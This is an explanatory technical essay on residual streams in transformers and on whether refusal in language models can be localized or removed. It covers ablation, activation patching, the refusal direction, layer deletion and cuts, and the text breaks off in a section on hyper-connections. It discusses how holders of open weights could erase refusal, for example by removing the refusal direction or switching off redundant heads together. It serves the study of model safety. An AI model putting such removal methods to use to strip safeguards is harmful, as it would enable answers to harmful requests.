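# Residual bypass paths and refusal: why safety behaviour in language models is hard to localize, and how hard it is to remove

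## What would it mean for refusal to sit in one place in a transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To turn one into a chat assistant, companies train it further so that it follows most instructions and declines some. If a user asks for help with a phishing scam, the assistant usually apologises and gives a reason for declining. Researchers call this refusal. It is most vulnerable in open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the network, because anyone who downloads those numbers can change them. If refusal depended on one small part of the network, a developer could monitor or protect that part, and an attacker could remove it.

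Most current language models are transformers, and their design makes it hard to say exactly what "one small part" means. Each part adds its result to a shared running total instead of just passing it to the next part, and whatever was already in the total bypasses that part unchanged.

### From a prompt to the first word of a reply

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. A series of blocks then updates the stream. Write $x_{l-1}$ for the stream before block $l$ and $f_l$ for what the block computes:

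$$x_l = x_{l-1} + f_l(x_{l-1})$$

The first term on the right is the residual connection, which carries the block's input past the block unchanged. All a block can do to the stream is add to it. It can cancel something by adding the negative, but it can't stand in the way. Applying the rule $L$ times gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l(x_{l-1})$$

so the final stream is the starting vector plus everything the blocks wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, call this view central to the field, because it lets a researcher split a computation into separate contributions. The sum looks tidier than it is. Each $f_l$ takes the stream as its input, so deleting block 5 removes one term and also changes what every later block receives. And since information can go through each block or round it, the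 number of routes doubles with every block.

The two types of block, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron), usually alternate. An attention block moves information between token positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so researchers can study one head on its own. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back to the stream. The intermediate values are called neurons.

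Normalization complicates this slightly, because models rescale the stream before reading from it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one contribution rescales all the others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fixed the divisor at its value from the undisturbed run, which makes each block's effect on the output an additive term.

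At the end, the model multiplies the normalized stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The first token of a reply therefore comes from the stream at the last position of the prompt.

### How studies measure refusal, and how the measures go wrong

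Refusal can be partial. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, classifies replies as full compliance, partial compliance or noncompliance based on whether they contain the output the user asked for, however helpful they are otherwise. Experiments on a model's internals may need thousands of measurements, so they often use a cruder test for refusal.

The cheapest measure looks only at the first token. On a given prompt, subtract the logit of a complying opening such as "Sure" from the logit of a refusing one such as "Sorry"; a large positive gap means that the model is about to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a variant. They chose for each model family a small set of tokens that tend to open its refusals, added up their probabilities to get $P$, and took the log-odds:

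$$\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

This takes one pass through the network and no generated text. It also picks up changes that a count of refusals would miss. If $P$ falls from 0.999 to 0.9, the model still nearly always refuses, but the log-odds drop from 6.9 to 2.2.

A single token is weak evidence of refusal, though. For Llama 3, Arditi and colleagues used the token "I", as in "I cannot", but one of their own edited Llama 3 models began a reply with "I'm happy to help!", which starts with the same token. The logit gap also has a weakness that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe for logit differences in general in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately pushes its output toward uniform guessing. On a harmful prompt, "Sorry" starts far ahead of "Sure", so this damage shrinks the gap and looks like evidence of where refusal sits. They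 recommend checking the individual logits as well as the difference.

Keyword matching classifies a reply by looking for refusal phrases in its text. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", appeared anywhere in it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) counted such phrases only at the start. A reply that supplies everything and ends with "I cannot recommend trying this" is a refusal under the first rule and compliance under the second. Both rules would count as a refusal a reply that Arditi and colleagues quote from an edited Qwen model, which declined to help with a break-in and then outlined one. Keyword matching can also count a reply as compliance when the model didn't do what was asked. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama model to prove that the Earth is flat, it politely explained that the Earth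 is round. That reply contains no refusal phrase and nothing harmful.

To catch such cases, studies use a second language model or a trained classifier as a judge of the reply. Researchers have to choose the judge's rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic reply without the actionable details as refusal. Another team could reasonably call the second kind of reply partial compliance.

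*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, compared automatic scorers with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 100 for perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 37.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.9, and several small models that the team had trained for the task scored a little over 80. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues used as their judge, scored only 39.0, but Meta built it to detect harmful content, and a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. One small model scored below zero because it often declined to judge the unsafe content.

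Newer judges still make errors that matter when measuring attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six scorers on 330 replies that were not outright refusals, of which humans had marked 73 as successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was right on 85.5% of the replies, only modestly better than the 78% it would have scored by marking every attack as failed. More than a third of the replies it marked as successful attacks were not, and each of these errors inflates the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given test.

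Gibberish is the worst case for scoring experiments that disable parts of a network, because disabling them can break the model. *SORRY-Bench* counts nonsense as refusal. When its harmful requests were written in codes and ciphers, the share that Mistral 7B fulfilled fell from 67% to 2% or less. The paper attributes such drops to most models failing to understand the requests, so they aren't evidence of better safety training. Keyword matching counts gibberish as compliance because it contains no apology. The same broken model can therefore look perfectly safe or completely stripped of its safeguards, depending on the scorer. For this reason, *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defenses for open-weight models, scores coherence and directness separately from harm. Scorers also disagree about models that aren't completely broken. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young,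 2026) compared models with refusal edited out and found that keyword counts and a judge model differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, with no consistent undercount.

### Four things "one place" could mean

People who say that refusal has a location may mean different things. The most literal meaning is that refusal sits in one component, which could be a head, a neuron or a whole block. If it sat in one head, switching that head off would end refusal and leave most other behaviour unchanged. But the residual connection always provides a route around any component, so information about a harmful request may still reach the output.

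The place could instead be the state of the stream at one depth, meaning all the vectors that leave a given block. Changing that state can change refusal, but the state is a very coarse location because the same vectors also carry the topic, the language and everything else that later blocks need.

A direction in the stream is a finer unit. If $r$ is a vector of length one, the dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how far the stream vector $x$ points along $r$, and a researcher can raise or lower that number without changing the rest of $x$. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction, the difference between the average stream vectors on harmful and on harmless requests. A direction is not tied to one depth in the network, because dozens of blocks can write along it and dozens can read from it. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusal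 need not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

The last candidate is a set of weights, the fixed numbers inside the matrices. Stream states and head outputs exist only while the model runs and change with every prompt, whereas weights stay the same between prompts, and any edit to them is included in every copy of the edited file. The set may be spread across the network. Arditi and colleagues prove that erasing one direction from the stream at every step is equivalent to editing every matrix that writes to the stream, so removing a single direction involves weights throughout the network's depth.

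### Switching parts off and swapping them

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with something uninformative and observing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning to the network, and later blocks may fail merely because the resulting stream is unlike those in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which keeps what all prompts have in common and removes what varies. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. That value is realistic, but the result depends on which prompt is chosen. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and still found that the results varied widely between them.

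In activation patching, researchers choose that other prompt deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component might hurt the completion because the component handled English, landmarks, or facts about places. Copying in its value from a run on "The Louvre is in" keeps the language and the type of question the same and changes only the landmark. For refusal, the pair might be a request for a phishing email and a request for a birthday email. The patch then tests whatever differs between the two, which includes the topic of the email as well as the harm.

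Patching can test whether a head's output is sufficient or necessary for refusal, depending on the direction of the patch. If we copy the output from the phishing run into the birthday run and the model refuses to write a birthday email, that output was sufficient to produce refusal. If we copy the output from the birthday run into the phishing run and the model writes the phishing email, the head's original output was necessary for refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and they use logic gates to show why.

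Suppose two heads, A and B, each switch on when a request is harmful, and a later block, C, triggers refusal if either is on. Alternatively, C might trigger refusal only if both are on.

| Test | C needs A or B | C needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, A switched off | still refuses | complies |
| Harmful request, A and B switched off | complies | complies |
| Harmless request, A switched on | refuses | still complies |
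| Harmless request, A and B switched on | refuses | refuses |

In the OR column, A and B are each sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole effect. Testing pairs would reveal this, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs, and there may be more than one backup head.

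The residual stream makes this arrangement easy to build. Suppose heads A and B each add 3 along some direction, and C responds when the total exceeds 2. Either head alone is then enough. If C's threshold is 5 instead, both heads are needed, and the same wiring acts as an AND gate. Whether A is necessary therefore depends on C's threshold, which inspecting A would not reveal. C is necessary in both versions because every signal in this toy circuit goes through it.

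Some papers use "sufficient" more strictly. Barez and colleagues test whether a set of components is sufficient by keeping it active and ablating everything else. A alone fails this test even in the OR circuit, because the test also ablates C; A and C together pass. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are stricter still. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they argue that a successful patch identifies a handle that is sufficient to change behaviour, but that calling it *the* mechanism requires further evidence that no other pathway would have the same effect. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method supported.

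The OR circuit also shows the difference between refusal being hard to localize and being hard to remove, which are easy to confuse. Refusal is hard to localize if tests of individual sites don't find one that accounts for it. It is hard to remove if a person who holds the weights cannot, with reasonable effort, turn the model into one that answers harmful requests coherently. In the OR circuit, refusal is hard to localize as long as the tests go one head at a time. But this isn't evidence that refusal is hard to remove, because an attacker can switch off A and B together, or erase the signal that both of them write, without working out which head did what. Refusal might instead depend on a single block that the model also needs for ordinary sentences, which would make it easy to find but hard to remove without ruining the model. Ablation and patching can test whether refusal is hard to localize.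 Testing whether it is hard to remove requires trying to remove it, measuring the attack success rate, and checking that the answers make sense.

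## What happens when blocks of a residual network are deleted?

Residual connections became standard in image recognition before transformers existed, and the first deletion experiments were done in that field. Deleting a block leaves its residual connection in place, so later blocks still receive that block's input. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from trained image classifiers, found surprisingly little damage, and explained this by counting the routes through the network. Other researchers have since repeated the deletions on language models with broadly similar results, but the explanation has held up less well.

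### Counting the routes

Take a network of three blocks. Substituting the first two updates into the third gives

$$x_3 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big) + f_3\Big(x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big)\Big)$$

Veit and colleagues call this the unraveled view. The routes are easier to see if we pretend for a moment that every block is linear, meaning that block $l$ just multiplies its input by a matrix $F_l$. Then each update multiplies the vector by $I + F_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and

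$$x_3 = (I + F_3)(I + F_2)(I + F_1)\,x_0$$

$$= (I + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + F_2F_1 + F_3F_1 + F_3F_2 + F_3F_2F_1)\,x_0$$

Each of the eight terms corresponds to one path. The term $F_3F_1$ is the path that goes through block 1, skips block 2 and goes through block 3. The term $I$ is the path that skips all three blocks. A path either goes through or skips each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths.

Deleting block 2 sets $F_2$ to zero, which removes the four terms that contain it and leaves $I$, $F_1$, $F_3$ and $F_3F_1$. Deleting either of the other blocks also removes half the terms, because half of all paths enter each block and half skip it. Without residual connections, the network would be the single product $F_3F_2F_1$, and deleting any block would break the only path.

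The numbers get large quickly. A transformer with 32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks has $2^{64}$ paths, about 18 billion billion.

### Deletion in image classifiers

Veit and colleagues mainly tested a residual network with 110 layers arranged in 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, an older design without residual connections. Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image, and deleting one of those did only modest damage. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since one layer is a fifteenth of the VGG and one block is a fifty-fourth of the residual network, but that difference would hardly explain a drop to chance. A 200-layer residual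 network trained on the larger ImageNet collection gave similar results.

These networks had not been trained to handle missing blocks. In the team's test, training with stochastic depth, which switches off a random selection of blocks at each step, made the network only slightly more resilient.

They then deleted several blocks at once. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the original $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand. (The paper prints a factor of $10^{-6}$, which would be right for twenty deletions.) The error rate rose from 6.1% to around 20%. The paper calls this a slight drop in performance, although the number of mistakes more than tripled. But guessing would get 90% of images wrong, so most of the network's ability survived. Twenty deletions caused a severe drop in performance.

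A third test swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which put some late processing steps before early ones. The error again rose gradually as the order became more scrambled.

Veit and colleagues concluded from this gradual decline that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of its paths. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and its performance drops gradually as models are removed. They add that a residual network is not a strict ensemble, because its paths share blocks and are trained together.

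### Why the short paths matter more

In a network of 54 blocks, the number of paths that enter exactly $k$ blocks is the binomial coefficient $\binom{54}{k}$. One path enters no blocks, 54 paths enter one block, and the number of paths is largest at $k = 27$. More than 95% of all paths enter between 19 and 35 blocks.

To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that determines how training adjusts each weight. For each path length $k$, they sent the gradient backwards from the output through $k$ randomly chosen blocks, bypassing the rest, and recorded its size at the input, repeating this 1,000 times. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They then multiplied its size at each length by the number of paths of that length to get the total contribution. Nearly all of the gradient came from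 paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Each block contains two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep in a 110-layer network.

As a check, the team trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept the paths short during training. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the normally trained network, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

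Deletion mostly destroys long paths. If $d$ of $n$ blocks go, the share of paths of length $k$ that survive is $\binom{n-d}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. For the 54-block network the formula gives:

| Blocks on the path | 1 deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | almost none |

So a single deletion removes half of all paths but less than a third of those in the range that carries the gradient. Counting only the paths in that range explains the results better than counting all of them, and it fits the severe drop at twenty deletions. But this explanation assumes that the trained network classifies pictures using the same paths that drive learning, and the gradient measurements only cover learning.

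### Deleting and rearranging layers in language models

In the language-model experiments, a "layer" usually means an attention block and an MLP block, so deleting one layer removes two blocks in the sense used so far.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first test of this kind on a transformer. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and replaced one layer at a time with a function that passes the stream on unchanged. They then measured how well the model predicted text from the Pile, its training dataset. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer worsened the predictions by an amount barely visible on their plot.

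In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) extended the test to four Pythia and four GPT-2 models, with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each layer with its neighbour, then tested the altered models on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of the computation in the middle layers can happen in either order.

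The first layer was again the exception. Lad and colleagues infer that it works as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the current token. If the whole layer is deleted, the second layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training, and the error spreads to later layers. The damaged models became very uncertain, spreading their probability over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers severely damaged the Pythia models but left most GPT-2 predictions intact. One possible reason is that GPT-2's developers used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so probably encourages redundancy. Another is that a GPT-2 layer contains fewer parameters, so each deletion removes less.

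Single deletions can't show whether the middle layers are interchangeable, so Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed whole stretches of middle layers at once. Their main model was the 32-layer Llama2-7B, whose weights they left unchanged. They tested each variant on science questions, common sense, word prediction, pronoun puzzles and school maths, using a scale where 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the intact model's score. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

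| What happens to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| All run at once on the same input; their average output goes back in, three times over | Least damage |
| Run one after another in random order | Gradual decline, nearly as mild |
| Run in reverse order | Gradual decline, somewhat steeper |
| All run at once, with their outputs averaged | Gradual decline, except in maths |
| Skipped | Gradual decline, steeper than all of the above |
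| Replaced by copies of the centre layer | Rapid collapse to guessing |

Running the layers in the wrong order shows that a middle layer can still do something useful with an input it never had in training. Without residual connections, a layer would be unlikely to manage this, because its input would be in whatever format the previous layer produced. Here all the middle layers read from and write to one stream, and Sun and colleagues found that the stream vectors at different middle depths are very similar. But the layers do different jobs, since the last row shows that copies of one layer are a poor substitute for the rest.

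The first and last few layers were again exceptions. The decline was similar when the team skipped the same percentage of middle layers in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Mistral 7B behaved like Llama, but Pythia 6.9B was more sensitive, especially to changes in layer order.

Maths performance fell the most. In one example, the model had to add up the cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. With some middle layers running in parallel, it set up every multiplication correctly but made arithmetic errors, such as calculating three times \$16.50 as \$50.50. It gave a total of \$192.50 instead of \$243. The reply was fluent and well organised despite these errors.

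### What newer models do with their depth

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B and the Qwen 3 family, which are newer than GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. They asked how much the other layers change when one is skipped, which earlier deletion studies had mostly left open. They ran a prompt normally and recorded what each layer added to the stream, then ran it again with one layer skipped and compared the later layers' additions with the originals.

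Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Skipping a second-half layer still altered the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second-half layers each seem to adjust the prediction without building on one another's results.

A variant of the test skipped the layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had little effect, except for a few at the very top. If harmful requests behave the same way, the information a model computes about a request and passes to the position where its reply begins comes mainly from the first half of the layers. This is a guess, because the test did not use harmful requests. Most of the measurements used ten maths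 problems.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer a third of the way up one model corresponded to a layer a third of the way up the other. They take this to mean that the deeper model does the same kind of work in smaller steps. If so, each of its layers does less, which would help explain why models with more layers tolerate a single deletion better.

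The pattern also appears in protein models, which are transformers trained on amino-acid sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) ran similar skipping tests on seven families of these models. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on the remaining computation, and in most the pattern was stronger in larger models. ESM3 was an exception, as skipping layers in its first half had the weakest effects. The location of the dispensable layers evidently depends on training and data as well as on the residual architecture.

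### Can a transformer work without the bypass?

All of these experiments delete a block and keep its residual connection. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) instead kept the blocks and removed the connections in three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet. The vectors at different token positions rapidly became almost identical, leaving little to distinguish one word from another. The paper proves that this happens in networks made only of attention, where each layer averages over positions and the averages converge extremely fast. They warn that the test on trained models exaggerates the effect, because removing the connections also gives every MLP block inputs unlike those it was trained on.

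Training a network without residual connections from the start is a fairer test. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) found that a standard transformer without them was untrainable, with the loss stuck around 7.5. Modifying attention made training possible, but the model then needed about five times as many steps to match a normal one. *Cutting the Skip* (2026) showed that a standard architecture could be trained without the connections if the starting weights were chosen carefully, though the method worked poorly beyond 12 layers.

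Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained a 24-layer transformer without residual connections. They combined orthogonal starting matrices, which preserve the length of vectors, with a more elaborate optimizer and an adjustment to attention that grows with depth. The model averaged 0.435 on eight common-sense tests, while two matching models with residual connections averaged 0.449 and 0.452. Guessing would score about 0.35 on this mix of tests, so the model without the connections lost about a sixth of the better model's margin over chance. It also trained at 1.7 steps per second, against 4.8 for the ordinary model with a simpler optimizer. Ji and colleagues accepted the lower scores and slower training because they wanted a model whose internal values survive rounding to low precision.

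Most developers have no reason to accept this drawback, and the bypass around attention seems especially hard to do without. *Always Skip Attention*, by Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, found that in image transformers, attention fails catastrophically to train without a bypass, while other parts only get somewhat worse. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, found the same asymmetry in small language models trained by ordinary methods. A model with 124 million parameters and both bypasses had a loss of 4.58. Keeping only the bypass around attention gave 6.04, and keeping only the one around the MLP gave 7.57, about the same as having neither. This is one independent researcher's work, and an earlier version of the code showed no asymmetry, but the later result held in all five matched runs.

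A working language model without residual connections would be a useful control for deletion experiments. Sun and colleagues suggested repeating their skipping and shuffling tests on such models. If these models broke as the VGG did, we could attribute the robustness to the residual connections. So far, the evidence that residual connections make language models robust to deletion is indirect.

### Is it really an ensemble?

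Lad and colleagues explain the robustness of language models as Veit and colleagues did, by proposing that training forms many shallow subnetworks and that losing a few does little harm. There are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation.

The eight separate terms for three blocks appeared only because we assumed that the blocks were linear. Real blocks are nonlinear, so we can't compute each path separately and add the results. Many MLPs, for example, use the function $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron in block 2 receives 2 from the original input and $-3$ from block 1. The sum is $-1$, so the neuron outputs 0. If we computed the two routes separately and added the results, we would get $2 + 0 = 2$. The real output has no unique division between the routes, because the block processes only their sum. Deleting block 1 changes the neuron's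 output from 0 to 2, so it changes even what the path that skips block 1 carries.

Dong and colleagues showed that the sum is exact for a network of attention layers without MLPs. The output splits into one term per path, and with $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers there are $(H+1)^L$ paths. But the terms aren't independent, because each head computes its attention weights from the residual stream, which includes the output of earlier heads. Deleting an early head therefore shifts the attention weights of later heads, which changes the terms even for paths that don't include the deleted head. Each head also belongs to many paths, so a fault in one head affects all of them together, whereas the members of a true ensemble can fail separately.

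The second difficulty is that counting paths does not measure their influence. If each of Pythia's 32 layers is treated as a unit, deleting either the first layer or the twentieth leaves exactly half the paths, but deleting the first wrecks the model and deleting the twentieth barely affects it. Replacing Llama's middle layers with copies of the centre layer does far more damage than skipping them, even though replacing them keeps the number of paths the same and skipping them reduces it enormously. Dong and colleagues measured influence more directly by training six-layer attention networks on small tasks and computing answers from randomly chosen paths of one length. Paths through a single head were right more than 80% of the time on a memory task and more than 60% of the time on a sorting task, while long paths did little better than guessing.

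The number of paths isn't a fixed property of what the network computes. For two common choices of nonlinear function $\sigma$, including $\max(0, z)$, $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$. A pair of neurons can therefore copy a number unchanged, and a wide enough MLP can replace its own residual connection. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) shows that, ignoring normalization, this generally takes as many extra neurons as the residual stream has entries. Rewriting one block this way halves the number of paths without changing any output.

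There is also a rival explanation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks keep improving an estimate of the same features. Deleting one block then skips one small improvement. Belrose and colleagues give a version of the argument for transformers. Write $h_j$ for the stream before layer $j$, $F_j(h_j)$ for what the layer adds, and $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss if the model made its prediction directly from $h$. If the additions are small, then starting from layer $i$

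$$\mathcal{L}(h_{\text{final}}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ge i} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient on the right points towards higher loss, so each layer helps reduce the loss by adding a vector that points the other way. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer did so at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but it was far stronger than chance would produce between vectors with millions of entries.

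Both readings predict that deletion will be mild and that reordering will do gradual damage, so the classic experiments can't decide between them. Each may be right about part of the network. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution hardly changes when an earlier layer in that half is deleted. The contributions are therefore nearly additive, and it is fair to compare this half to an ensemble. The comparison fits the first half poorly because the layers there depend on one another. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists the path view as one of several theories of why residual connections help, alongside the ideas that they let a block leave its input nearly unchanged and that a deep residual network approximates a continuous process.

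For refusal, the biggest problem is that nearly all the reassuring results are averages, which can hide the loss of a whole ability. For example, Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but made the model worse at maths. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. Refusals are rare in ordinary text, and they often depend on the first word of the reply. If a layer mattered for one token in a thousand, deleting it could make the model get all of those tokens wrong while lowering average accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. In any case, GPT-2 and Pythia were never trained to refuse, so no deletion test on them could have shown whether refusal survives.

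## Which points inside the network can no route avoid?

Counting the paths reveals little about which ones matter, but the wiring determines whether they all pass through a common point. A cut is a set of points chosen so that every path from input to output passes through at least one of them. Information cannot bypass an intervention that covers a whole cut, so a cut is the natural place to look for control over refusal.

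We can find a point that no route can avoid by drawing the transformer as a graph with a node for each token position at each depth, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) does for its patching experiments. Information moves up from each depth to the next, and attention also carries it from earlier positions to later ones.

A route can avoid any single block because, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) notes, every attention and MLP block has a residual connection around it. One path even skips every block and takes the last token's own vector to the output. That path is no use for refusal, though, since the last token of a chat prompt is usually a formatting marker that is the same for every request. The request sits at other positions and can reach the reply only through attention, so every route from request to reply passes through at least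 one attention block. But the attention blocks span the whole depth of the network, and a model without them couldn't read the prompt at all.

### Every position at one depth

The residual stream's state at one depth, taken at all token positions, is a more compact set of points that no route can avoid, because later blocks get all their information about the prompt from it.

Information can bypass a single position in the residual stream, because later attention can read the other positions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that tell a model to avoid a word. It replaced the stream at one position with its value from a baseline run and measured the probability of the forbidden word. In layers 0 to 17, the probability changed by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. At layer 27, in cases where the model had obeyed, the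 probability rose by 0.38.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tracked how information moved between positions. Swapping a name in the input reduced a model's preference for the correct description. Copying back the original vectors at the name's position restored 93% of that preference at layer 12, 56% at layer 16 and none at layer 24. By then the information had moved to marker tokens elsewhere in the text. Copying back the vectors for the names, markers and descriptions together restored at least 86% at every layer.

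Near the output, every route to the next token passes through a single vector, the one at the last position, because nothing moves between positions after the last attention block. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the last token's residual stream a "full bottleneck" for the computation at that position, because the model adds every update at that position to the stream.

However, each token in the reply adds a new position. Suppose we change the prompt's vectors at layer 20 and then let the model write. When it processes its first reply token, attention in layer 10 still reads the prompt's unchanged vectors at that layer. The information then reaches layer 20 at the new position, where we haven't intervened. To block this route, we have to intervene at every new position too.

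### The cost of acting on everything

The full state carries everything the model has computed about the prompt. Suppose the earlier requests for a phishing email and a birthday email have the same number of tokens. If we copy the full state at some depth from the birthday run into the phishing run, the model writes a birthday email, because the copy removes the phishing request along with the refusal. This would happen at any depth in any transformer of this kind, so we learn nothing about refusal from it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls patching at all positions "uninformative" for this reason, and patches the stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

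*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* looked for parts of the state that could be discarded because later blocks don't use them. It found none after layer 8 of a small model with a 768-entry residual stream. Together, the later attention heads read from the whole stream.

To control refusal, we have to act on part of the state, such as the refusal direction. But only the full state is guaranteed to lie on every route. If we erase one direction, the rest of the state still gets through, and later blocks may be able to detect from it that the request is harmful.

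### Three blocks and a threshold

Suppose three blocks each add 2 units along a refusal direction, starting from 0, and the model refuses if the final total is above 3. Normally the final total is 6. The table shows the total at successive points in the network under different changes.

| Change | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | refuses |
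| Delete block 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | refuses |
| Erase the direction after block 1 only | 0 | 2 | 4 | refuses |
| Erase it after block 2 only | 2 | 0 | 2 | answers |
| Erase it after block 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | answers |

Deleting any one block leaves 4, so testing blocks one at a time would not identify any as necessary for refusal. Erasing the direction after block 1 also leaves 4, because blocks 2 and 3 write it again. Erasing it at the end leaves 0, because no later block can write it again.

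The state after block 1 is a cut, but erasing the direction there doesn't stop the refusal, because blocks 2 and 3 can still detect signs of harm in the rest of the state, such as in the vectors that represent the words of the request. Replacing the whole state with one from a harmless request would have removed those signs too.

The example makes three assumptions. The first is that writes simply add up, which leaves out the rescaling by normalization.

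The second assumption is that refusal depends on a single direction, which the model reads only at the end. If block 3 had already read that direction and used it to raise the score of "Sorry" along a different direction, erasing the first direction after block 3 would not undo the increase. Arditi and colleagues erase the direction at every step, so they don't have to choose a depth.

The third is that later blocks don't react to the change. Suppose blocks 2 and 3 add their 2 units only if some of the direction is already present. Deleting block 1 would then leave 0, so one deletion would end refusal. Or suppose block 3 adds 4 whenever the direction is missing. Erasing the direction after block 2 would then leave 4 instead of 2, and the model would still refuse.

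### Four streams instead of one

Some newer models use hyper-connections, which run several residual streams in parallel. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input vector for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary residual update.

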